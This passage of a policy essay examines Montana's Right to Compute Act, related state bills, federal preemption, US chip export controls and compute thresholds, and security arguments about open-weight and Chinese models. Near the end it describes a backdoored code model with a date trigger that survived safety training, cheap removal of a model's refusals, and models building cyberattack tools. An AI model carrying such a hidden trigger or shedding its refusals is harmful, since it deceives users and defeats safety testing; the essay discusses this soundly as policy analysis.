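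Missoula County's lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the county suspended new and expanded data centres for a year and began a study of their effects. Many residents wanted a permanent ban, but the study found one "likely not permissible" under the act, according to MTPR's *Missoula County releases draft study on data center impacts* (2026). Kidston reports in *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations* that the county may still be able to regulate noise, backup power, water use and location. Residents have since drafted more than 70 pages of zoning rules. To pass the act's test, they tried to limit the rules to physical infrastructure and documented effects on neighbours.

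The first lawsuit to rely on the act challenges an ordinance in the city of Missoula. In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of a data centre and essentially prohibited data centres within city limits, except for some small-scale uses. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre, sued the following month. The company says the ordinance makes it impossible to expand, Yellowstone Public Radio reported in *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The city answers that the act does not let data centre companies "locate wherever they please".

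The city's answer would be strong if the ordinance only steered data centres to suitable districts, as zoning normally does, but weaker if it left them almost nowhere to go. A judge might also postpone the question, because CubCloud complies with the current rules and its complaint concerns a future expansion. In mid-November the case was still at an early stage, and no court appears to have applied the act in any other case. Montana's other disputes over data centres in 2026 were mostly about whether residents could put the issue on the ballot.

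A common criticism is that a right to compute mainly protects data centres and the companies that build them. Supporters' own statements and lobbying lend this some support. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank that campaigned for the state's Right to Compute Act, said the act would make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment", according to the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*. Internet companies have also lobbied for a right to compute elsewhere through their trade association, NetChoice.

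Kendall Cotton, who runs the Frontier Institute and is helping with CubCloud's case, replies that broad rules aimed at big technology companies "can harm the little guys the most". He has a point about CubCloud, whose data centre is smaller than many apartments, and the act protects a laptop as much as a warehouse full of servers. But home users have gained little from it so far, because no Montana government seems to have tried to stop them. A legislature concerned mainly with home users could protect private ownership and home use and leave large data centres to ordinary zoning, though such a law would attract fewer corporate supporters. Montana's cryptocurrency mining law, *Right to mine digital assets* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), has a clause for people who mine at a private residence, so a similar clause for home computers should not be hard to draft.

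### A state ban on possessing one model

Suppose criminals use Kimi K3 to attack a hospital in Billings, and a Montana agency responds with a regulation banning possession of the model's weights. A local bookkeeper who uses K3 for her clients' accounts challenges the regulation.

Protecting hospitals is surely a compelling interest, but the agency would have difficulty showing that the ban was necessary and narrowly tailored. It would have to explain why punishing intruders was not enough, and why it should ban K3 when equally capable models remained legal. The ban would also take the model away from the bookkeeper and everyone like her. The agency would probably lose on these facts. It might win if K3 could do something exceptionally dangerous that no other available model could, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a pathogen, because punishing someone after an epidemic would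 not undo the harm. But the agency would have to prove that K3 could do this, and the most convincing evidence might not exist until someone had tried to make a pathogen with it.

The agency could also argue that, because the act protects only "lawful purposes", it does not protect possession of K3 once possession is illegal. Critics see this as a fatal flaw in the act, since the state could avoid the right by outlawing whatever it wished to restrict.

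The bookkeeper has a good argument that "lawful" describes her purpose, keeping accounts, which is legal whatever tool she uses. If a restriction could itself make her purpose unlawful, no restriction would ever fail the test, and courts generally avoid readings that leave a statute without effect. This reading would not protect a swindler, because fraud is illegal with or without a model. Harder cases would arise if officials described a rule about tools as a rule about purposes, for example by creating an offence of "keeping accounts with unapproved AI". A court would then have to look past the wording, and nobody knows yet whether Montana's courts would do so.

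The result changes if the legislature itself enacts the ban. On its face the act covers state laws, but it is an ordinary statute and cannot stop a later legislature from passing a law that conflicts with it. Judges try to reconcile statutes where they can, but they would have little room to do so if a later law made it a crime to possess K3, so the ban would very likely prevail. The bookkeeper would then have to rely on the state or federal constitution. The act's findings would support her argument under the Montana constitution but would not decide it.

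This weakness is already a practical matter in Montana. State senator Ellie Boldman has requested a bill for the 2027 session that would ban large data centres statewide (Boldman, 2026, *Montana should be first to ban data centers*). Kidston reported about 50 requests for bills on data centres by November. The commissioners of Yellowstone County, where a company is building a very large data centre, have asked legislators to amend the act to preserve counties' zoning powers (KTVQ, *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers*).

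Supporters can answer that a right is useful even if the legislature can repeal it. Until that happens, counties and agencies have to justify their rules, and legislators who want an exception have to vote for it in public. This is a real benefit, but it is more a check on local government and officials than a guarantee against the state. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo.

### Bills in other states

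New Hampshire considered such an amendment, which would have provided that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed" and listed no exceptions. The House Judiciary Committee, whose chairman was one of the sponsors, recommended against it 17 to 0, and the House killed it on 7 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

Ammon's ordinary bill, HB 1124, got further. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) is close to Montana's act, but it adds privacy to the rights that computing embodies and omits the duty to write a risk-management policy. It also avoids Montana's ambiguity by forbidding the government to restrict computing "or otherwise infringe" the owner's rights, so a restriction alone triggers the test. A House committee backed the bill 15 to 0, and the House passed it by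 voice vote in March. In May the Senate sent it to "interim study", and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), a local advocacy group's page on the bill, counts 96 public comments against it and 11 in favour, though the people who wrote in may not represent the state.

Ohio's version, HB 392, would matter most to the accountant. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* explicitly protects lawful possession of computational resources, as well as their lawful use, development and deployment. But it binds only local governments and state agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes the General Assembly. Its test would therefore apply to a Columbus ordinance against her model but not to a state statute. This is more candid than Montana's approach, since a legislature can't reliably bind its successors anyway.

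The Ohio bill would also forbid local governments to "maintain" an unjustified restriction, which would open existing rules to challenge. That is awkward in Ohio, where more than 100 local moratoriums on data centres were in force by September, according to *Lame duck data center legislation?* (Henry, 2026). WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026) reports that voters approved all 21 local measures to restrict or block data centres in November. A House committee approved an amended version of the bill, HB 392, on 10 June. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House as of mid-August, and no later vote has come to light. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the session ends in December.

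South Carolina's bill, H. 4657, opens with the same language as Montana's. Its sponsors introduced it in January 2026, and it went to a House committee. LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) listed no further progress by mid-June, so it almost certainly died with the two-year session.

These bills resemble one another partly because ALEC promotes a model Right to Compute Act, which it made one of its "Essential Policy Solutions" for 2026. Business NH Magazine found that HB 1124 mirrored the model's language. An ALEC official testified for the bill in the House, and the group's lobbying arm urged the Senate to pass it. Shared drafting is common in state politics and doesn't make a bill wrong, but it can spread errors between states. Montana's act and Ohio's bill both cite an international AI standard "4200", apparently a mistake for 42001.

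### Federal law

No state could give the accountant a right against the federal government, because under the US Constitution valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Montana's act defines government entities as state and local bodies only, and a separate section provides that nothing in the act pre-empts federal law. If the Commerce Department restricted exports of a chip or Congress banned a model, the act would be no defence.

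Keeping a model privately at home would not put it beyond the reach of federal law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), two Californians argued that federal drug law could not reach cannabis that patients grew or used at home for medical reasons, which their state allowed. The Supreme Court disagreed, because home-grown cannabis could affect the interstate market. The government would have an easier case for regulating model weights downloaded from a host in another state. In 2009, Montana declared that guns made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation, but a federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2013.

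States have one way to resist a federal ban on possessing a model, which is to tell their police not to help enforce it. They could rely on a 1997 case in which the Supreme Court agreed with Jay Printz, a Montana sheriff, that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. Withholding help might make the ban harder to enforce, because finding a file on a private computer requires a search and there are far fewer federal agents than local officers. Montana's act contains no such instruction to police.

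Supporters can fairly say that much of the regulation comes from states. MultiState was tracking 986 AI bills across all 50 states during the 2025 sessions, so a right that bound only state and local governments could prevent many bad rules. But the measures that began the dispute over Kimi K3, and the order that took Anthropic's models offline, came from the federal government. If Congress made it a crime to possess K3, the bookkeeper in Billings would have no more protection than the accountant in Ohio, and both would have to rely on the federal Constitution.

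## The case for treating computing power as a security asset

The federal government, whose laws override any state law granting a right to compute, has so far regulated AI mostly by regulating chips. Supporters want the government to control a powerful technology by controlling the input that is hardest to obtain. Nuclear inspectors track uranium for a similar reason, since the physics is widely known but few countries can enrich the fuel.

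### Why chips are easier to govern than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its standard form. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The paper cites the US government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The same problem applies to model weights. A chip, however, is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one person is using all of its capacity.

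Large concentrations of chips are also hard to hide. A Microsoft data centre of the kind that trained GPT-4 probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, as a cloud company does when it closes a customer's account. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Very few firms make the best chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government with influence over those firms can therefore influence nearly everyone who trains a leading model.

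Sastry and colleagues list many ways a government could use this influence. It could keep a register of advanced chips, or make cloud companies check who their largest customers are. More drastically, chips could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a digital licence. They are cautious about that idea, because hackers could hijack the mechanism and governments could abuse it.

The arguments above don't answer the objection that the law should punish conduct and leave code alone, but Sastry and colleagues have a separate argument that addresses it. Running a trained model takes so little computing power that regulators can't expect to find every computer doing it. Some harms, such as those from an engineered virus, would also spread far beyond the person who caused them. When the damage would be too large for anyone to compensate for, the state has to act beforehand, and it has the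 best chance of detecting the risk during training. They would reserve compute controls for risks of this kind and leave fraud and most other crimes to the ordinary police.

The argument therefore concerns a small part of computing. By the paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

### How the limit reached a gaming card

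The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it was powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included connection speed because training a large model means joining thousands of chips together. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its data-centre chips with slower connections.

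BIS closed this gap a year later with new rules. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the rules replaced the connection-speed test with one for "performance density", which is processing power relative to chip size. They also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips to China through third parties. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as keeping China from technology it needs to modernise its military.

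BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 660 by the bit length gives a score of 5,280, which is above the limit of 4,800. The card does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same (330 × 16 = 5,280), which is why the formula includes the bit length. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, but the regulation doesn't count it.

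The limit is just below the 4,992 scored by Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that the rules were meant to keep out of China. By late 2022, a gaming card, the RTX 4090, could already do more arithmetic than the A100. The card fell outside the first version of the rules only because it exchanges data slowly with other cards, and it came under them when BIS dropped the test for exchange speed.

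Gaming cards got some special treatment. If a chip's maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, the chip stayed outside the main control unless it scored 4,800 or more. At or above that score, exporters could still use an exception to the licence requirement. After BIS revised the rules in April 2024, there were two exceptions, one that required the exporter to notify BIS and one that did not (Publicnow, 2024). Shipments to China required notice. Nvidia chose to make a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700. The 2024 revision also clarified that the limits apply to laptops containing the restricted chips, according to Money.ro's *Washingtonul a revizuit regulile menite să îngreuneze accesul Chinei la cipuri*.

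There is a reasonable case for covering a card like this. Sastry and colleagues point out that someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming cards, and a determined buyer might accept the loss of efficiency. But TPP is a poor guide to what a card can do in a private home. Nvidia's older RTX 3090 has the same 24 GB of memory as the RTX 4090 but a TPP of only about 2,270, less than half the limit. Both cards can hold Muse Glimmer, and the older one reads its memory only about 7% more slowly, so the accountant in Ohio would hardly notice the difference.

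As hardware improves, more and more ordinary machines will also exceed a fixed limit. The RTX 5090, which followed the RTX 4090, scores about 6,700. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such limits at least once a year.

### A control on weights that never took effect

The Biden administration published a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and caps on imports by many others.

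It also contained the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the control covered closed weights, so weights published for anyone to download needed no licence. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and American export rules generally don't cover published material.

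Under the exemption, a developer with a very capable model would have needed permission to copy the weights to a server in some foreign countries, but not to publish them for anyone in the world to download. One fair security objection is that this exempted the releases nobody can reverse. The exemption makes more sense if the purpose was to stop rivals from stealing or quietly acquiring the best American models, which in early 2025 were mostly closed. A rule with this exemption would do much less to prevent people from misusing models they had downloaded.

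Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, on the grounds that it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that BIS told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. The regulation stayed on the books for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. The category for model weights went with it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. (Orders aimed at particular models, such as the one that Anthropic received in June 2026, are a separate matter.)

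The administration also relaxed the controls on chips for a time. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip whose TPP is about three times the limit. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

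This history weakens the government's position more than it weakens the argument for controlling chips. If advanced chips are a security asset, it is hard to justify approving hundreds of thousands of them for a rival's technology companies. That could be a reason for stricter controls, but a court or a voter might ask how firmly officials believe in the danger when the rules change with each administration, and changed twice within one of them.

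### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import an Nvidia H100 chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. For years this seemed to be legal, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its rules, since nothing is shipped to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to China.

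*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other countries. BIS argues that these companies could otherwise use American chips to train and run models that help with weapons or espionage. The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence" chips because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

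The rule also reaches chips already abroad. If a data centre in Jakarta starts serving a Chinese company on this scale, its owner must get a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This applies even if the company gets access through a middleman. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. BIS separately requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

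The threshold for "a large amount" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TechCrunch calculated that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It would take about 2,270 RTX 4090 cards to reach the same threshold.

This is far below what training a leading model requires. Sastry and colleagues assume an H100 achieves 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 750 of them would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, and finishing in 100 days would take about 39,000. BIS seems to have wanted to catch much smaller projects, as well as companies that run models on a large scale. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote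 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

The rule is open to legal challenge. WilmerHale, a law firm, doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to regulate computing as a service, because BIS itself had supported a bill, not yet law, that would grant that power. BIS also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

The rule affects people who run models at home indirectly. If Moonshot did build Kimi K3 on export-controlled servers in Thailand, as the White House alleged, and the new rule works, future Chinese models may arrive later or be less capable. People in Ohio or Billings would keep the right to run the models already on their disks, but they would have fewer good models to download.

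### Following chips after they leave the country

Denying people access to chips works less well in practice than in theory because buyers smuggle them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats large-scale smuggling as a threat to the export controls. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

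The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved that month, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they have ended up in the wrong country. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. The department could require chips to answer a signal in a way that reveals roughly where they are. It could also rely on periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, but Rehman considers these too weak because a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

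The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill and called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says the company's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The company has since undermined the association's objection by announcing, at the end of November, that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits.

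By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, and would also restrict remote access. The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

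Lau and colleagues credit a corporate scandal with adding momentum to the bills, though it has no bearing on whether tracking works.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act covers chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country, so the accountant's graphics card would be exempt. Nvidia might still find it cheaper to put the same tracking feature in every card. A feature that only reported the card's location on request would be a minor intrusion, but one that slowed or stopped the card when it couldn't reach a server would be a serious problem for someone who bought it to work offline. The committee text that Rehman quotes doesn't require a feature of the second kind, but opponents of compute governance worry about what a later Congress might add once the hardware allows it.

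### What a training threshold misses

Export controls limit where chips can go, while training-compute thresholds, such as the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 operations, identify models by how much computation was used to train them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the same threshold for which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Neither kind of rule registers someone who runs a finished model at home. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, therefore needs about this many operations:

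2 × 30 billion weights × 1 million tokens = 6 × 10^16

A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, more than *War and Peace*. At its measured speed on an RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer generates that many in less than four hours, using about 6 × 10^16 operations. That is less than a billionth of the 10^26 threshold, which the card would need about 700,000 years to reach at the same speed. Even Mistral Large 4 needs only about 10^17 operations for a million tokens, because it uses only 52 billion of its weights for each token.

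Regulators could not solve this by lowering the threshold to cover home users. A rule that applied at 10^17 operations would apply to everybody, since a modern gaming card can do that much arithmetic in a few minutes of play. Regulators also could not tell from the number of operations what a user is doing, because summarising a client's tax file and writing malicious code take the same number per token.

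A threshold could instead apply to the model, so that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations carried legal duties wherever it ran. But most models small enough to run on a gaming card would probably fall below it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. A 30-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. This estimate leaves out some later stages of training, which now use more computing power than they used to, but the gap is large.

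Small models can also be dangerous in a narrow field. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. This adjustment is sensible, but it requires officials to know what a model is for as well as how much computation it took.

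### How advocates of compute governance reply

Sastry and colleagues accept most of this. They say compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when anyone can download the weights, and they advise governments to exclude consumer hardware as far as possible. Anyone who cites their paper in favour of licensing home computers is going against its recommendations. They argue that controls on compute can be worth having even if they never apply to private machines.

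The most capable models will probably keep appearing first at the few companies with enormous data centres, even as older abilities become cheap. A government that watches those data centres can learn early what is coming and prepare before people can run similar models at home. Sastry and colleagues want society to use the large computers it can govern to build defences against whatever people may later do on small ones it can't. For example, a company could use a new model to find and fix holes in its software before criminals have a model as good.

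How much this helps depends on how long the interval lasts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was roughly six months behind the best public models. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, though probably not all the old equipment in hospitals and power stations. It is very little time to develop a vaccine. Kimi K3 was also much too large to run on a gaming graphics card, so defenders may have longer before comparable abilities reach ordinary homes.

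Advocates can also say that scale matters for running models as well as training them. One card generating 75 tokens a second can help one person with one task. In principle, the 750 H100s at the threshold of the new remote-access rule could run the same model nearly 50,000 times as fast. Attacking many targets at once with thousands of AI agents would therefore require a large data centre or many rented chips, either of which would be easier to notice than a home computer. This is a good reason to make cloud companies check on their biggest customers. The argument does not apply to harms that need only a few correct answers, such as a protocol for making a pathogen.

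The remaining reply is that controlling training protects the public before any weights exist to download. This works only if the government also acts on what it learns. If officials discovered that an American company was training a dangerous model, they would still need a rule on release to stop it from publishing the weights, and such a rule has its own legal problems. The United States has far fewer options with a Chinese developer. It can make chips harder to get, but once the developer has trained the model and posted the weights, anyone in Ohio who has a computer with enough memory can run it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that models needing little compute will require "other policy approaches".

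## The case that capable models on private hardware endanger security

Chip controls do not affect a model that is already on someone's disk. People who want further restrictions have two worries. One is that somebody will use a capable model to do serious harm, which could happen with Meta's models as easily as with Moonshot's. The other is about models made in China, and it would remain even if no user intended harm. Politicians often treat these worries as one, but they rest on different facts and support different rules.

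### Harm that nobody can see or undo

Suppose an AI company discovers, a week after releasing a model, that it gives accurate help with making a nerve agent. If customers use the model through the company's servers, engineers can block such requests the same day and search the logs for anyone who has already made one. If the company has published the weights, it can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The old version stays on thousands of disks, and the company has no logs of what people ask it.

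A mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay because a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. Delaying a harmless model by three months deprives the public of it only for that time. Since nobody fully knows what a new model can do on the day it comes out, this difference is a good reason to test models before release, and probably the strongest point on this side. But holding back one model achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one the following week. Delay also keeps the model from defenders, such as the Hugging Face team that needed an open model during a break-in.

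A company that hosts a model can also notice patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one customer spreading a suspicious project across dozens of accounts, but nobody can notice them when the model runs locally. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights however they like, including for cyberattacks. He adds that the Chinese government faces the same problem, since Xi Jinping has called for both open source and "security and controllability".

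The refusals that developers train into a model offer limited protection once people have its weights. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut one recent model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

For a published model to cause a disaster, several things have to happen, and each depends on a premise that critics can dispute:

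| What has to happen | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model that can help with something very harmful | Open-weight models have such abilities, or soon will |
| Someone who wants to do harm gets it running | Such people exist, and can buy or rent a large enough machine |
| The model helps them | They can get past its refusals |
| They succeed where they would otherwise have failed | No textbook, expert or closed model would have served them as well |
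| Nobody stops them | A company hosting the model would have caught them, and the police and other safeguards don't |
| The release does more harm than good | Defenders using the same model don't prevent at least as much harm |

Few people dispute that a determined user can get past a model's refusals. The most contested premise is that an attacker would have failed without the model, which is the question of marginal risk.

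The chain can matter even if it is very unlikely for any particular user. If *n* people have a model, and each independently has a small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a million users has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5%. If a company monitored every conversation and stopped nine in ten attempts, that chance would fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and the real *p* is zero if the model can't help with anything catastrophic. But the formula shows why people with this worry aren't reassured by the fact that nearly all users are harmless, which they already accept.

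The best recent evidence that these models endanger security concerns hacking. In the foreword to the congressional report that Uren reviewed, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) discuss the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. They write that in September an American AI developer found the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The American developer competes with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, called the model the most capable open-weight release so far at cyber tasks, though this compares it only with other open models.

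The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source AI tool from China that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use such models, but not that the attacker needed one or ran it on his own hardware.

The main reply is that a ban on running models at home would not stop the people it was meant for. An American ban would bind law-abiding users but not hackers abroad, and a hacker in the United States who is willing to rob a bank would be unlikely to delete his copy. The misuse argument therefore supports action before a developer publishes a model much better than it supports restrictions on private users afterwards. It also doesn't justify complacency about hosted models, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed.

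### What the House committees investigated

On 20 November 2026, the two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report containing the fullest official statement of the case against Chinese models. Their inquiry had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and later expanded to include DoorDash. Over seven months the committees obtained documents, written answers and briefings from the companies and reviewed some of their internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held private meetings with agencies and researchers.

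Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models" and that most of its AI activity runs on American ones.

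DoorDash said its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. That is a low threshold for a company of DoorDash's size, so the number is better evidence of how freely its engineers experiment than of how much the business relies on Chinese models. The public learned that Anysphere had used Moonshot's model only after an independent developer identified it.

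The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy and hard to track. Bot Mutiny gives their estimate that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing for the models they used, so there were no invoices to show that use. The committees attributed the models' popularity to price, flexibility and quality. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

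They also concluded that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, and that Beijing is deliberately giving models away to make other countries dependent on them. Finally, they found that the risks are growing and that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

Only the last of these directly concerns the danger of running a model. Whether Moonshot copied Anthropic's work doesn't affect whether Kimi K3 is hazardous to someone who runs it. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the three companies. The committees describe the companies as illustrative, and they have a classified annex that may contain stronger evidence. But the published case studies provide little evidence of harm,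 though they are good evidence that the models are widely used.

### Where the data goes

Moolenaar said when the investigation began that Chinese AI companies "are beholden to Chinese law" and could have to hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 does require organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse, though it could hand over only the data it has.

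DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to DeepSeek. An earlier report by the China committee examined this and called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. If the accountant instead downloads DeepSeek's weights and disconnects her computer from the network, her clients' files stay on her computer. Airbnb's arrangement is in between, because it sends customers' messages to American companies that run Alibaba's Qwen for it. Those companies receive the data, but Alibaba doesn't.

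| How someone uses a Chinese model | Who receives the prompts |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's own app or API | The developer |
| On an American company's servers | The American company |
| On an offline computer at home | Nobody else |

The China specialist Samm Sacks makes the same distinction in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, arguing that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server. The committees largely accept this and acknowledge, according to IANS, that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company runs the models in the United States. Moolenaar still maintains that other risks remain when companies use their own infrastructure. He could be right, but he needs an argument that doesn't depend on data reaching the developer.

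Chinese law can still influence what a developer publishes. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the company took the list down and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. If Z.ai has to defer to the state about this, it might also have to defer about what it puts into its next model. But the law binds the company, not the model file, so if someone in Ohio uses their own copy of GLM-5.3 to look for flaws, the Chinese government doesn't learn the results.

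### What the weights might hide

A model could do harm without sending data to anyone. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester who never tried the second date would have seen nothing wrong. A hostile developer could use a less obvious trigger, such as the name of a particular company, and nobody can find such a trigger by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model.

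The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote worse code for some users than for others, and tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones for outsiders to hijack. The committees cite similar drops in code quality when prompts mention politically sensitive subjects. These findings matter to a company that uses the code, but they don't prove sabotage. When the security firm CrowdStrike found an effect of this kind in DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, it thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate attempt to write bad code.

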